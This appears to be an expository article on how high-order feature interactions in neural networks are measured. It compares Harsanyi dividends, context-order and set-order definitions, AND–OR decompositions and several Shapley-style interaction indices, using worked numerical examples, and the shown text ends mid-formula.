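# High-Order Feature Interactions in Neural Networks: What They Measure and How to Test Them

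## How interactions are measured and why their meaning is disputed

A feature interaction is the part of a neural network's output that depends on a combination of inputs and not on each input separately. A feature is any unit of the input that a researcher can keep or remove: a word in a sentence, a patch of an image, a column in a table of patient records. Explanations of a network's output usually give each feature one importance score, but these scores cannot show an effect that two words have only together. To find such effects, researchers mostly remove features, run the network again and compare the outputs. This simple method works even when nobody can inspect the network's inner workings. However, when an interaction depends on a large part of the input, it is unclear whether it shows how the network handles that particular input or is a by-product of removing features.

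*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding interactions in long inputs. Its running example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model has to classify as positive or negative. "Never" and "fails" both seem negative on their own, but together they express praise. Methods that score one word at a time assign positive sentiment to both words, which is misleading for a word like "fails".

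### Four scores and one number

To measure how the two words interact, a researcher makes copies of the sentence, called masked inputs, with some words replaced, here by a special mask token (written □ below). The network scores each copy, and v(S) is the score of the copy that keeps the words in the set S and replaces the rest. (Kang and colleagues use S for the words they replace.) The score Kang and colleagues use is the logit of the positive class. Here it works like log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to "positive". It is above zero when the network favours "positive" and below zero when it favours "negative".

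If every copy keeps "Her", "acting", "to" and "impress", there are four copies to score. The scores here are invented, except that masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative, as Kang and colleagues report.

| Input | Kept from the pair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | both words | +3 |
| Her acting never □ to impress | "never" | −1 |
| Her acting □ fails to impress | "fails" | −2 |
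| Her acting □ □ to impress | neither | +1 |

The mixed difference is the first score minus the two middle ones plus the last, so 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 7. In symbols, for features i and j and a set S of other features that every copy keeps (the context), it is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) regroups the formula into a form that is easier to understand, the contribution of i when j is present minus the contribution of i when j is absent. With "fails" in the sentence, adding "never" raises the score from −2 to +3, a gain of 5. With "fails" masked, adding "never" lowers the score from +1 to −1, a loss of 2. The difference between +5 and −2 is 7. Starting from "fails" gives the same answer (+4 with "never" present, −3 without it). If the two words acted independently, the difference would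 be zero. Averaging the two effects of each word gives +1.5 for "never" and +0.5 for "fails". Both averages are positive, which explains the odd result from a method that scores single words.

A feature's effect on the score is conditional on context when its size or direction depends on which other features are present. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) classifies the ways this can happen in tabular data. Other features may amplify an effect, make it redundant because they carry the same information, switch it off (Oh calls this "gated"), or reverse it. For example, "fails" reverses the effect of "never", at least when "fails" is the only other word being added or removed.

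The mixed difference does not distinguish these cases. As Oh points out, an OR function at a point where both inputs are on has the same pairwise interaction value as an AND function at a point where one input is off, although the logic is opposite. In Oh's tests, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating, while labels built from the separate effects were correct in 74 to 76% of such cases. So the value 7 does not show what kind of dependence it represents, and whether that dependence is genuine is a separate question.

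The number also belongs to one context. Mask "impress" as well and the same pair may interact quite differently. Deng and colleagues therefore average over contexts of equal size, and call an interaction high-order when the context holds nearly all the other features. (Other authors use "order" for the number of features that interact.)

### Why a missing feature needs a stand-in

The calculation requires a score for the sentence without "never", not a mask token in particular, but most networks cannot supply that score. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show formally that a model is a function of a complete list of features, so someone must construct a different function that accepts any subset. They require this function to agree with the original model when every feature is present and to ignore the values of absent features. They count 26 existing methods based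 on some form of feature removal. Some methods substitute zeros or grey pixels, others draw values from the data, and a few train a separate model for each subset.

These two conditions determine v only for the intact sentence. Of the four scores in the table, only the +3 describes the network's ordinary behaviour; the other three also depend on the chosen masking convention. With a smaller context, all four scores depend on it, because all four copies then contain replacements.

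Some researchers delete "never" and join the remaining words, and word removal is the default in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026). But the result, "Her acting fails to impress", is a complete sentence with its own meaning, so it is hard to see it as the original minus some information.

The choice of replacement values matters even when the model's formula is fully known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the function f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1). With zeros as replacements, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the two features receive equal importance scores. With (1, 0) as the reference for the same function, replacing x₁ changes nothing, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, and x₂ receives all the credit.

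### Two descriptions of the same interaction

The dispute is easiest to see in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021), a study of image classifiers by Cheng, Chu and colleagues. They describe high-order interactions as complex, because these depend on specific collaborations among most of the pixels in an image and so represent one specific input, but also as simple, because they measure "how the absence of a few pixels destroys the global feature" of the image. Cheng and colleagues see no conflict between the two descriptions. They support the first with experiments on bird heads and mislabelled images, and use the second to explain why networks learn more interactions in near-complete contexts than in medium-sized ones.

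Both descriptions are correct. In the table, masking "never" in the intact sentence lowers the score by 5 points, masking "fails" lowers it by 4, and masking both lowers it by only 2. The mixed difference is again 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. This can mean that "never" and "fails" work together given the rest of this sentence, or that masking both does less damage than their separate effects would suggest. No experiment could favour either phrasing, because both come from the same four scores with the same signs.

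The main disagreement is over what the 7 is evidence of. On the conditional-dependence reading, it shows how the network combines features given the rest of this particular input. Deng and colleagues hold a version of this view for images. They argue that a bird's head is ambiguous on its own and that the body, pose and background resolve the ambiguity, so high-order interactions capture global relations in the picture. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, go further for language models and treat interactions as "primitive inference patterns". On the removal-artefact reading, the 7 results from removing words and is little evidence of how the network uses the intact sentence.

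An earlier paper, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), found strong interactions in networks when about 90% of a photograph's patches were already visible. At that stage, another 5% tells people almost nothing new, so the paper concluded that networks and people rely on different visual patterns. That may be true, but the hidden patches were filled with the average pixel value, and the networks were not trained on photographs with flat squares in them. It is therefore hard to tell whether the networks were sensitive to global structure or to the squares.

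Lou and colleagues find that a small set of interactions, typically 50 to 150 per prompt, closely reproduces the model's score on every masked version of the prompt. They take this as a sign that the interactions are more than visual artefacts, but it is weaker support for the conditional-dependence reading than it seems. If the mask distorts the scores, that distortion is already part of v, and a decomposition that reproduces v will reproduce it too.

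### What "artefact" can mean

Some of the confusion arises because people who call an interaction an "artefact" may be making any of three complaints, each of which needs different evidence.

The mildest is redescription, where the interaction restates something simpler, as in the 5 + 4 − 2 calculation. Another example is the division of interactions into AND effects, which need every feature in a set, and OR effects, which need any one of them. Lou and colleagues compute OR effects by swapping the roles of kept and masked features and flipping the sign. Applied to all four scores in the table, this turns an AND interaction of +7 into an OR interaction of −7. In practice, their method learns how to divide the score between the two kinds. Redescription is a good reason to be careful with words like "complex", but it is no reason to doubt the number.

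A more serious objection is that the network may be reacting to the values that replace the masked input. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a vision network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out patches irrelevant to the diagnosis, the prediction changes to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. A systematic shift of this kind is called missingness bias. It also complicates the proof that only a few interactions matter, because one of the proof's conditions, as listed in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), implies that a network's confidence does not fall much on masked inputs.

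A missingness bias need not create an interaction, however. Suppose each mask lowers the score by the same amount c. The mixed difference subtracts the copies with one mask and adds the copy with two, so the bias contributes c + c − 2c = 0. The bias does contribute when the effects of the masks are not additive. If either mask alone lowers the score by 2 points and adding the other lowers it no further, the bias contributes 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and only 5 of the 7 points of interaction between "never" and "fails" come from the words.

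Researchers disagree about how often replacement values introduce bias in text. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) accepts that zeros and averages can add artificial signals, such as grey or black dots in an image, but argues that a mask token in a sentence does not. Lou and colleagues likewise treat their replacement as a state of no information. Sridhar and colleagues, however, count special tokens among the replacements that often cause bias. Some evidence supports the first view. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* compares word removal, attention masking and token substitution on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that the score for recognising interactions changes by at most 0.05. This suggests that the choice of method matters little for CLIP, but the test covered only the influence of one feature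 on another, not interactions among many features.

Finally, even with a perfectly neutral replacement, an interaction can arise from the arithmetic alone, for example from the choice of output scale. Suppose two words of praise each add 2 to the log-odds, so that the scores are 0 with neither word, 2 with either and 4 with both. The mixed difference is zero. As probabilities, the same scores are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and the mixed difference becomes −0.28, because a probability has little room left to rise as it nears 1. Statisticians have long known about this effect. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls such an interaction removable and gives a simulated example in which taking the logarithm of the outcome eliminates it. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls an interaction "mechanical"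 when it comes purely from the nonlinear relationship between log-odds and probability. Deng and colleagues and Lou and colleagues use log-odds as their scores, which avoids that nonlinearity, though others in the output may remain.

The other arithmetical source is noise. A mixed difference combines four scores, so if each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the result has a standard deviation of 1.0. Interactions among more features combine more scores. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) states that small noise in the output can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially high-order ones. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm failed in practice because it amplified noise.

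If the conditional-dependence reading is right, a high-order interaction should keep its sign and rough size under every replacement that actually removes the feature's information, and should change with the content of the input. If the removal-artefact reading is right, the interaction should vary with the choice of replacement, the number of masks and the output scale, and should appear even among features that are irrelevant to the answer. A single interaction can be part dependence and part artefact, like the 5 points and the 2 points above, so a useful test has to estimate how much of it each reading explains.

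## Two meanings of "order"

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) report in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that high-order interactions in three language models are usually close to zero. Deng and colleagues report strong high-order interactions in every kind of network they tested, including four language models. These results are compatible because the papers define order differently. Ren and colleagues count the features that make up the interaction (set order), whereas Deng and colleagues count the other features that stay in the input while one pair interacts (context order). The same network can therefore have near-zero interactions at high set order and strong ones at high context order.

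### Set order

The measure behind set order is the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi used in a 1963 paper on bargaining. For a set S of features it is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. The calculation starts with the score of the copy that keeps all of S, subtracts the scores of the copies that keep all but one of its features, adds back those that keep all but two, and so on. What is left is the part of the output that belongs to the whole set and to no smaller one. Mathematicians call the same formula the Möbius transform, as *shapiq* (2024), a paper on a software library for computing interactions, points out.

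*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out the case of two features, and the invented scores for "Her acting never fails to impress" fit it if the other four words stay in every copy. The scores were +3 with both words, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and +1 with neither. The dividends are then:

- neither word: 1
- "never": −1 − 1 = −2
- "fails": −2 − 1 = −3
- "never" and "fails" together: 7, as before

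With two features, the dividend of the pair is the mixed difference. With three, the dividend needs eight scores, but a shorter way to get it is to take the mixed difference of i and j with the third feature k present and subtract the mixed difference with k absent. Ren and colleagues list this as the recursive property, and it holds for sets of every size. A dividend of set order three is therefore the change in a pair's interaction when a third feature is added, a dividend of set order four is the change in that change when a fourth is added, and so on.

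A network can have a large dividend at a high set order only if its output depends on many features being present together. Ren and colleagues give the example of an interaction among 100 features, which disappears if any one of them is masked. They regard such patterns as overfitted and rare. To prove that only a few interactions matter, they assume that dividends above some set order are zero.

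### Context order

Under the other meaning of "order", the interaction always involves two features, i and j. Deng and colleagues compute the pair's mixed difference in every context S of m features and call the average I^(m)(i, j).

The context order m runs from 0, where all input variables outside the pair are masked, to n − 2, where none of them are. Deng and colleagues stress that low and high orders describe the same pair in different contexts, not different pairs.

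The two measures are linked by a short piece of algebra. The score of any copy is the sum of the dividends of all sets that the copy contains in full (the proof comes at the end of the section). The sets inside S ∪ {i, j} fall into four groups: those with neither i nor j, those with only i, those with only j, and those with both. Call the sums of their dividends A, B, C and D. Then

- v(S ∪ {i, j}) = A + B + C + D
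- v(S ∪ {i}) = A + B
- v(S ∪ {j}) = A + C
- v(S) = A

and the mixed difference is (A + B + C + D) − (A + B) − (A + C) + A = D. So the interaction of i and j in context S is the sum of I(T ∪ {i, j}) over all T inside S. The pair's own dividend is in that sum, and so is every dividend that the pair forms with any of the kept features.

Averaging over contexts gives a compact formula. A context of m features contains C(m, t) subsets of size t, where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t things from m. Let D_t be the average dividend of all sets made up of i, j and t others. Then

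I^(m)(i, j) = D_0 + C(m, 1) D_1 + C(m, 2) D_2 + … + C(m, m) D_m.

Deng and colleagues (2021) gave this link only as a sum over all context orders, so it doesn't show which orders each dividend affects. The version for a single m shows two things that are easy to miss.

First, a high context order does not imply a high set order. The pair's own dividend D_0 counts in full at every m, so a network that only combines features two at a time still shows "high-order" interactions in the context sense. Even a curve that is strong at both ends and weak in the middle can arise without dividends above set order three. If D_0 is −1 and D_1 is 2/(n − 2), the pair's interaction rises in a straight line from −1 to +1 and passes through zero halfway.

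Second, many tiny dividends can add up to a large interaction. With 20 features and a context of 18, there are 816 ways to choose three companions for the pair. If the dividends of those five-feature sets average only 0.001, which would look like zero on a plot, together they contribute about 0.8 to the interaction. Individual dividends near zero, like those Ren and colleagues plot, are therefore compatible with strong interactions at high context orders. The context-order curve alone does not show whether those interactions come from a few pairs or from thousands of small terms.

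### Three toy functions on both scales

Three functions of n features (n ≥ 3) show how much the scales can differ. Each equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| Function | Condition for a score of 1 | Dividends by set order | Interaction of i and j by context order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair AND | i and j are both kept | 1 for {i, j}, 0 for every other set | 1 at every m from 0 to n − 2 |
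| Full AND | all n features are kept | 1 for the full set (order n), 0 for every other set | 1 at m = n − 2, 0 below |
| Full OR | at least one feature is kept | +1 for every set of odd order, −1 for every set of even order (the empty set gets 0) | −1 at m = 0, 0 above |

For the pair AND, adding j to any context that already contains i raises the score from 0 to 1. Under set order, this interaction appears only at order 2, while under context order it is spread evenly across all orders.

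Of the three, only the full AND is high-order on both scales. The mixed difference for i and j is 0 unless all the other inputs are present, in which case it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

The full OR is unusual because its dividends stay non-zero up to the full set even though its mixed difference is zero in every non-empty context. With an empty context, the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is present. With any other feature present, all four scores are 1, so the mixed difference is zero. The dividends alternate between +1 and −1, and they cancel exactly when the link formula adds them up for any non-empty context. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the sky by finding a blue patch anywhere in the image. This rule is very simple, but with ten patches it has 1,023 non-zero dividends. Ren and colleagues prefer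 to treat the whole OR as one concept and remove it before computing dividends.

Dividends can also grow with set order even when nothing in the output does. Another example in the same paper is a score that is +1 when the number of kept features is odd and −1 when it is even. The mixed difference of any pair is +4 or −4 in every context, but the dividend of a non-empty set S has size 2^|S|, with a sign that alternates with set order. A set of ten features therefore gets a dividend of size 1,024, although the score is always +1 or −1. This makes it risky to compare raw dividend sizes across set orders.

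### The context scale read from the other end

Researchers usually describe a masked input by the features it keeps, but they could also describe it by the features it is missing. Let w(R) = v(N \ R) be the score when the features in R are removed and all others are kept. The network, masked inputs and scores are the same for v and w, and only the labels differ. The reversal identity is that **the interaction of i and j at context order m in v equals their interaction at context order n − 2 − m in w**.

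To prove it, take any set R that contains neither i nor j, and let S be the features that are left after taking away R, i and j. If R has n − 2 − m features, S has m. Now translate each score:

- w(R ∪ {i, j}) = v(S)
- w(R ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j})
- w(R ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {i})
- w(R) = v(S ∪ {i, j})

The mixed difference in w is w(R ∪ {i, j}) − w(R ∪ {i}) − w(R ∪ {j}) + w(R). In terms of v, this equals v(S) − v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) + v(S ∪ {i, j}), which is the mixed difference in v. Every R of size n − 2 − m corresponds to exactly one S of size m, so the averages are equal too.

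When a photograph is cut into 100 patches, the context order of an interaction between two of them can count either the other patches that are present or the other patches that have been removed. If all 98 others are present, the interaction has context order 98 by the first count and 0 by the second. It measures whether removing both patches from the intact photograph does more or less damage than the two separate removals would suggest. Cheng and colleagues use the first count when they call high-order interactions global and complex. By the second count, the same interaction sounds simple, because computing it never requires removing more than two patches. Similarly, they describe low-order interactions as simple, local concepts, but an interaction at context order 0 by their count is measured after the other 98 patches have been removed. A high context order is therefore no evidence that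 the network does anything complex. Such evidence has to come from how the measured interaction changes when the pictures or the training change.

The identity also affects statements about how much each order contributes to the output. Deng and colleagues split the network's output exactly into single-feature effects and pair interactions:

v(N) − v(∅) = Σ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)) · I^(m)(i, j),

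where the second sum runs over all context orders and all ordered pairs. The highest context order gets the smallest weight. With ten features, the weight is 1/90 at the top of the scale and 9/90 at the bottom. But apply the same formula to w and translate back, and the result is a second exact split:

v(N) − v(∅) = Σ [v(N) − v(N \ {i})] − Σ (m + 1)/(n(n − 1)) · I^(m)(i, j).

Now the top order has the largest weight, and the signs have flipped. The first split starts with nothing and adds parts of the input, while the second starts with the intact input and removes parts. Neither is more correct, so whether high-order interactions "contribute little to the output" depends on the starting point as much as on the network.

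Keeping and removing features are interchangeable in the algebra but not in a trained network. At context order n − 2, no copy has more than two replaced features. The Harsanyi dividend of a pair is the interaction at context order 0, so in the photograph it comes from images with at most two patches visible and the rest replaced. This matters for the removal-artefact reading because, if more replacements distort the scores more, the distortion is worst at low set orders and low context orders. Researchers can reduce this problem by masking only some of the input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, for instance, masks words in a multiple-choice question and its options but keeps the words of the surrounding template in every copy.

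### AND, OR and the sparsest split

A Harsanyi dividend acts like an AND: it counts only when every feature in its set is kept. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, illustrate it with "sit down and take it easy", where "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only as a group. Their counterexample is a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing". Either word is enough to make the review negative, and the effect disappears only when both are masked. They call this an OR interaction and compute it as

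I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(N \ L), summed over all subsets L of S,

for every non-empty set S.

This is the dividend formula with a minus sign in front and w in place of v, which swaps kept and masked features as Lou and colleagues do. The OR statement "at least one word is present" is false exactly when the AND statement "all words are absent" is true.

With ten features, the swap turns the 1,023 alternating dividends of the full OR from the table into a single OR interaction of +1 with set order 10. But it turns the full AND's single dividend into 1,023 alternating OR terms.

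For a pair i and j, the AND interaction is their mixed difference when everything else is masked, I^(0)(i, j). The OR interaction is minus their mixed difference when nothing else is masked, −I^(n−2)(i, j). So the quantity that Deng and colleagues assign the highest context order appears in an AND–OR analysis, with its sign reversed, as an interaction of order two.

Li and Zhang show that the same output can be written entirely with AND interactions or entirely with OR interactions. They assume that networks use a mixture, and they let an optimiser find it. For each masked input T, they divide the score into two parts,

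v_AND(T) = ½ v(T) + γ_T and v_OR(T) = ½ v(T) − γ_T,

compute AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second, and adjust the numbers γ_T to make the sum of the absolute sizes of all interactions as small as possible. (Li and Zhang write p where later papers, including *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, write γ.) There is one γ for every masked input, so ten features give the optimiser 1,024 free numbers. Li and Zhang also allow a small error in each score, for which they suggest a limit of 5% of the gap between the intact and the fully masked input.

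For the full OR on ten features, the sum is 1,023 with AND interactions only, 512 with an even split, and 1 with OR interactions only. The optimiser should pick the OR-only description, which is clearly the best. This choice greatly changes the reported order, even though the network and the scores are the same. In the AND description the most common order is 5, with 252 interactions, while in the OR description the only interaction has order 10.

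The sparsest split need not be unique, either. Take three features and a score of 1 when at least two of them are kept. These descriptions all reproduce it exactly:

| Split | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Sum of absolute sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | none | +1 for each of three pairs | −2 | 5 |
| OR only | none | +1 for each of three pairs | −2 | 5 |
| Mixed | +1 for each feature | none | −1 as AND, −1 as OR | 5 |

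No split gets below 5, so the sparsity rule does not favour any of them. A chart of interaction strength by order would show a total of 3 at order two for the first two splits and nothing for the mixed one. Li and Zhang start their optimisation from an even split, which is already at the minimum here, so their method would stay there and report pairs. With another starting point, it could report single features. A real network's scores will rarely produce an exact tie, but near-ties are more likely, particularly when the method tolerates errors of a few per cent.

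AND–OR extraction is still a reasonable method, and for the sky example it clearly improves on dividends alone. But the set order it produces depends on both the network and a preference for short descriptions, so papers that compare low and high orders after extraction should check that the comparison holds under a different split. The context-order interaction avoids this problem because it is computed directly from v.

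### Why the fit is always perfect

The claim that dividends add up to the scores still needs its proof. It says that for every set T of kept features,

v(T) = Σ I(S), summed over all subsets S of T.

When each I(S) is replaced by its definition, the score v(L) of each subset L of T appears once for every set S that contains L and is contained in T. The sign is plus if S has an even number of features more than L, and minus if it has an odd number. When L is smaller than T, there are as many plus signs as minus signs, so v(L) cancels. Only v(T) is left, because it appears just once, with a plus sign, when S is T.

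The proof makes no assumption about v, so the scores could come from a trained network, an untrained one or a random number generator. The formula converts the scores of the 2^n masked inputs into 2^n dividends without losing information. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) describes the Möbius transform as linear and invertible on all functions of this kind. *Faith-Shap* (2022) makes the equivalent point that AND functions form a basis, so any function of kept and removed features is a weighted sum of them. Computing the full set of dividends is therefore a change of coordinates, so the dividends fit any set of scores exactly.

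Some papers base much stronger claims on this result. Li and Zhang use exact reconstruction as their definition of a "faithful" explanation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* calls it the universal matching property and concludes from it that interactions can be seen as the inference patterns that make up a language model's internal logic. This does not follow, because by the same argument a table of random numbers would have an internal logic made of inference patterns.

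The uniqueness of the decomposition does not help. Ren and colleagues rightly say that the dividends are the only numbers that reproduce every score when each one acts as an AND. Li and Zhang prove the same for OR interactions, so the same output has two exact decompositions, each unique for its type of interaction. For the sky detector, one has 1,023 terms and the other has one. If both types are allowed together, there are about twice as many terms as scores, and every choice of the γ_T fits the scores exactly, unless the method deliberately allows errors.

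A good fit with only a few interactions does tell researchers something about v, because random scores would not allow it. But v includes the masked inputs, so the fit cannot distinguish between the two readings of a high-order interaction. Suppose a researcher swaps the mask token for a different one and half the dividends change sign. Each set of dividends would exactly reproduce the scores it was computed from, but neither fit would show which set, if any, describes how the network processes the intact sentence.

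## How attribution methods compute interaction scores

An input of 20 words has 1,048,576 dividends, too many to read. Attribution methods compress them into one score per feature, pair or small set, using a rule called an interaction index. The choice of index can change a score's size and even its sign. In the worked example below, four standard indices give the same pair of features scores of +1, +0.6, 0 and −1 from the same sixteen network outputs.

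### Four ways to average over contexts

All four indices start from the mixed difference, extended to sets of any size. For a set S and a context T that contains none of its members,

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S.

For a pair S, Δ_S v(T) is the mixed difference, and with an empty context T it is the Harsanyi dividend I(S). In general, Δ_S v(T) is the sum of I(S ∪ R) over all subsets R of T, by the same algebra that links the two kinds of order. Every average of Δ_S v(T) over contexts is therefore a weighted sum of the dividends of S and the larger sets that contain it.

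The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value, which scores a single feature by adding the features in random order and averaging the change in output when that feature arrives. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the version for sets. Fuse the members of S into one item, shuffle it with the other features, and compute Δ_S v(T) with T as everything that comes before the item. The result is

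Σ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S v(T) = Σ I(R) / (|R| − |S| + 1),

where the first sum runs over contexts T and the second over all sets R that contain S. A fused pair is equally likely to land in any of n − 1 positions, so every context order from 0 to n − 2 has the same weight.

This index has no maximum order. An effect among ten features adds 1/9 of its size to the score of each pair of those features, 1/8 to each triple, and so on, so the same effect is counted many times. If the output rises by 1 only when all of 20 features are present, the 190 pair scores add up to 10. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the index for amplifying interactions.

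The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, 1/2^(n−|S|), so a set R that contains S contributes I(R)/2^(|R|−|S|). Most subsets of a large set contain about half its members, so weighting every context equally does not weight every context order equally. With 100 features, about 95% of the weight for a pair falls on contexts of 40 to 58 other features. High-order effects add little to the index. For example, a dividend among ten features adds 1/256 of its size to the score of each pair of those features.

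The Shapley–Taylor index requires a maximum order k. Sets smaller than k simply receive their own dividend. A set of exactly k features receives

(k/n) Σ Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|) = Σ I(R) / C(|R|, k).

All effects above the maximum order k thus go to the sets of size k, in equal shares. For pairs, the context consists of the features that come before both i and j in a random order. Since one of the two usually comes early, smaller contexts get more weight, and context order m has weight 2(n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)). The first exact split that Deng and colleagues use has the same weights, so it is the Shapley–Taylor index of order two.

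The Shapley–Taylor scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), unlike those of the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. But this means that a pair's score combines its own interaction with a share of larger ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a higher k reduces the problem but makes the explanation longer. *Faith-Shap* criticises the rule for inordinately favouring the largest sets. Another drawback is that, with k = 2, a single feature's score is v({i}) − v(∅), which uses only inputs with at most one feature left. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), the index satisfies an axiom about unused features when the replacements for removed features do not depend on the kept ones, but not when they do.

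Faith-Shap treats the problem as a regression. It looks for scores, for all sets up to a maximum order, whose sums come as close as possible to v on the masked inputs, while matching the intact and the fully masked input exactly. The weights in the regression are those that produce the ordinary Shapley value when the maximum order is one. Solving it for a maximum order of two gives, with r = |R|,

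- for a pair: Σ 6/(r(r + 1)) · I(R), over all sets R that contain the pair
- for a single feature i: I({i}) − Σ 2(r − 2)/(r(r + 1)) · I(R), over all larger sets R that contain i.

The pair score gives most weight to medium-sized contexts, but the peak is much broader than Banzhaf's. Effects above the maximum order partly go into the single-feature scores, with the opposite sign. If the output rises by 1 only when four features are all present, each of the six pairs gets +0.3 and each single feature gets −0.2. The negative scores reduce the total from 1.8, the sum of the pair scores, to 1, and do not mean that any feature lowers the output.

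The table shows how much of a dividend each pair inside the set receives.

| Index | From a set of 3 | From a set of 4 | From a set of 10 | Contexts with most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/9 | every order equally |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/256 | close to half the features |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/45 | small |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 3/55 | medium, with a broad peak |

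### One example, four answers

Suppose a network scores copies of a phrase that each keep some or all of its four words, a, b, c and d. The full phrase scores +9, any other copy that keeps both a and b scores −3, and the rest score 0. The only non-zero dividends are −3 for {a, b} and +12 for the full set, which brings the score from −3 to +9.

The mixed difference of a and b is −3 when c and d are both masked, −3 when only one is masked, and +9 when neither is. Each index takes a different weighted average of these three numbers.

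| Index | Weights for context orders 0, 1 and 2 | Score of a and b | Score of every other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +1 | +4 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0 | +3 |
| Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | −1 | +2 |

Depending on which of these indices a researcher used, they would conclude that a and b reinforce each other, are redundant or do not interact. Each calculation is correct, but the pair behaves in opposite ways in different contexts, and no single average can show that. A statement like "these two words interact positively" therefore means little unless the researcher names the index.

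As the number of features grows, the averages give almost no weight to the nearly intact input. For a pair among 100 features, the context that keeps all the others has a weight of 1% in the Shapley interaction index, 0.06% in Faith-Shap, 0.02% in Shapley–Taylor and effectively zero in the Banzhaf index. Any distortion from heavy masking therefore affects these scores directly, and they may not reveal a pair that interacts only when the input is nearly intact.

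### Archipelago and group ablation

Some methods use one or two chosen contexts instead of averaging. *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) proposes Archipelago, which finds interacting groups and scores them in separate steps. The score of a group G, called ArchAttribute, is v(G) − v(∅), the value with everything outside G masked minus the value with the whole input masked. It equals the sum of the dividends of all non-empty subsets of G and excludes every effect that involves a feature outside G.

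Group ablation removes the group G from the full input and measures the drop in output. Its score, v(N) − v(N \ G), is the sum of the dividends of all sets that share at least one feature with G. Neither ablation nor ArchAttribute has a maximum order. In the four-word example, ArchAttribute gives {a, b} a score of −3 and {c, d} a score of 0, while ablation gives them 9 and 12. Ablation counts the +12 in full for both groups, so its scores for separate groups can add up to far more than the output.

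Neither score measures an interaction as this field defines it, because both are non-zero even for features that act independently. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, make this objection to ArchAttribute, which they show to be a Shapley value for groups. The disagreement is clearest in an example both papers use, the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Tsang and colleagues think an explanation should give "bad" and "awful" a negative score together, since both are negative words. Janizek and colleagues report positive interactions between such words and explain them as saturation, meaning that once a review contains one harsh adjective, another adds less. If each word alone lowered the score by 2 and both together lowered it by 3, ArchAttribute would be −3 and the mixed difference would be −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1. Both numbers are correct, since ArchAttribute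 measures the total effect of the two words and the mixed difference measures how far that total departs from the sum of their separate effects.

This also affects the main experiment on Archipelago. Tsang and colleagues compared phrase scores for BERT, a language model, with human ratings of how positive or negative each phrase is. The correlation was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.64 for group ablation, 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. But people rated the total sentiment of a phrase, while the two Shapley indices measure only the non-additive part, so their low correlations are not evidence that they measure that part badly.

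The detection step, ArchDetect, does use mixed differences. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the strength of a pair is

½ [Δ_{ij} v(∅)]² + ½ [Δ_{ij} v(N \ {i, j})]²,

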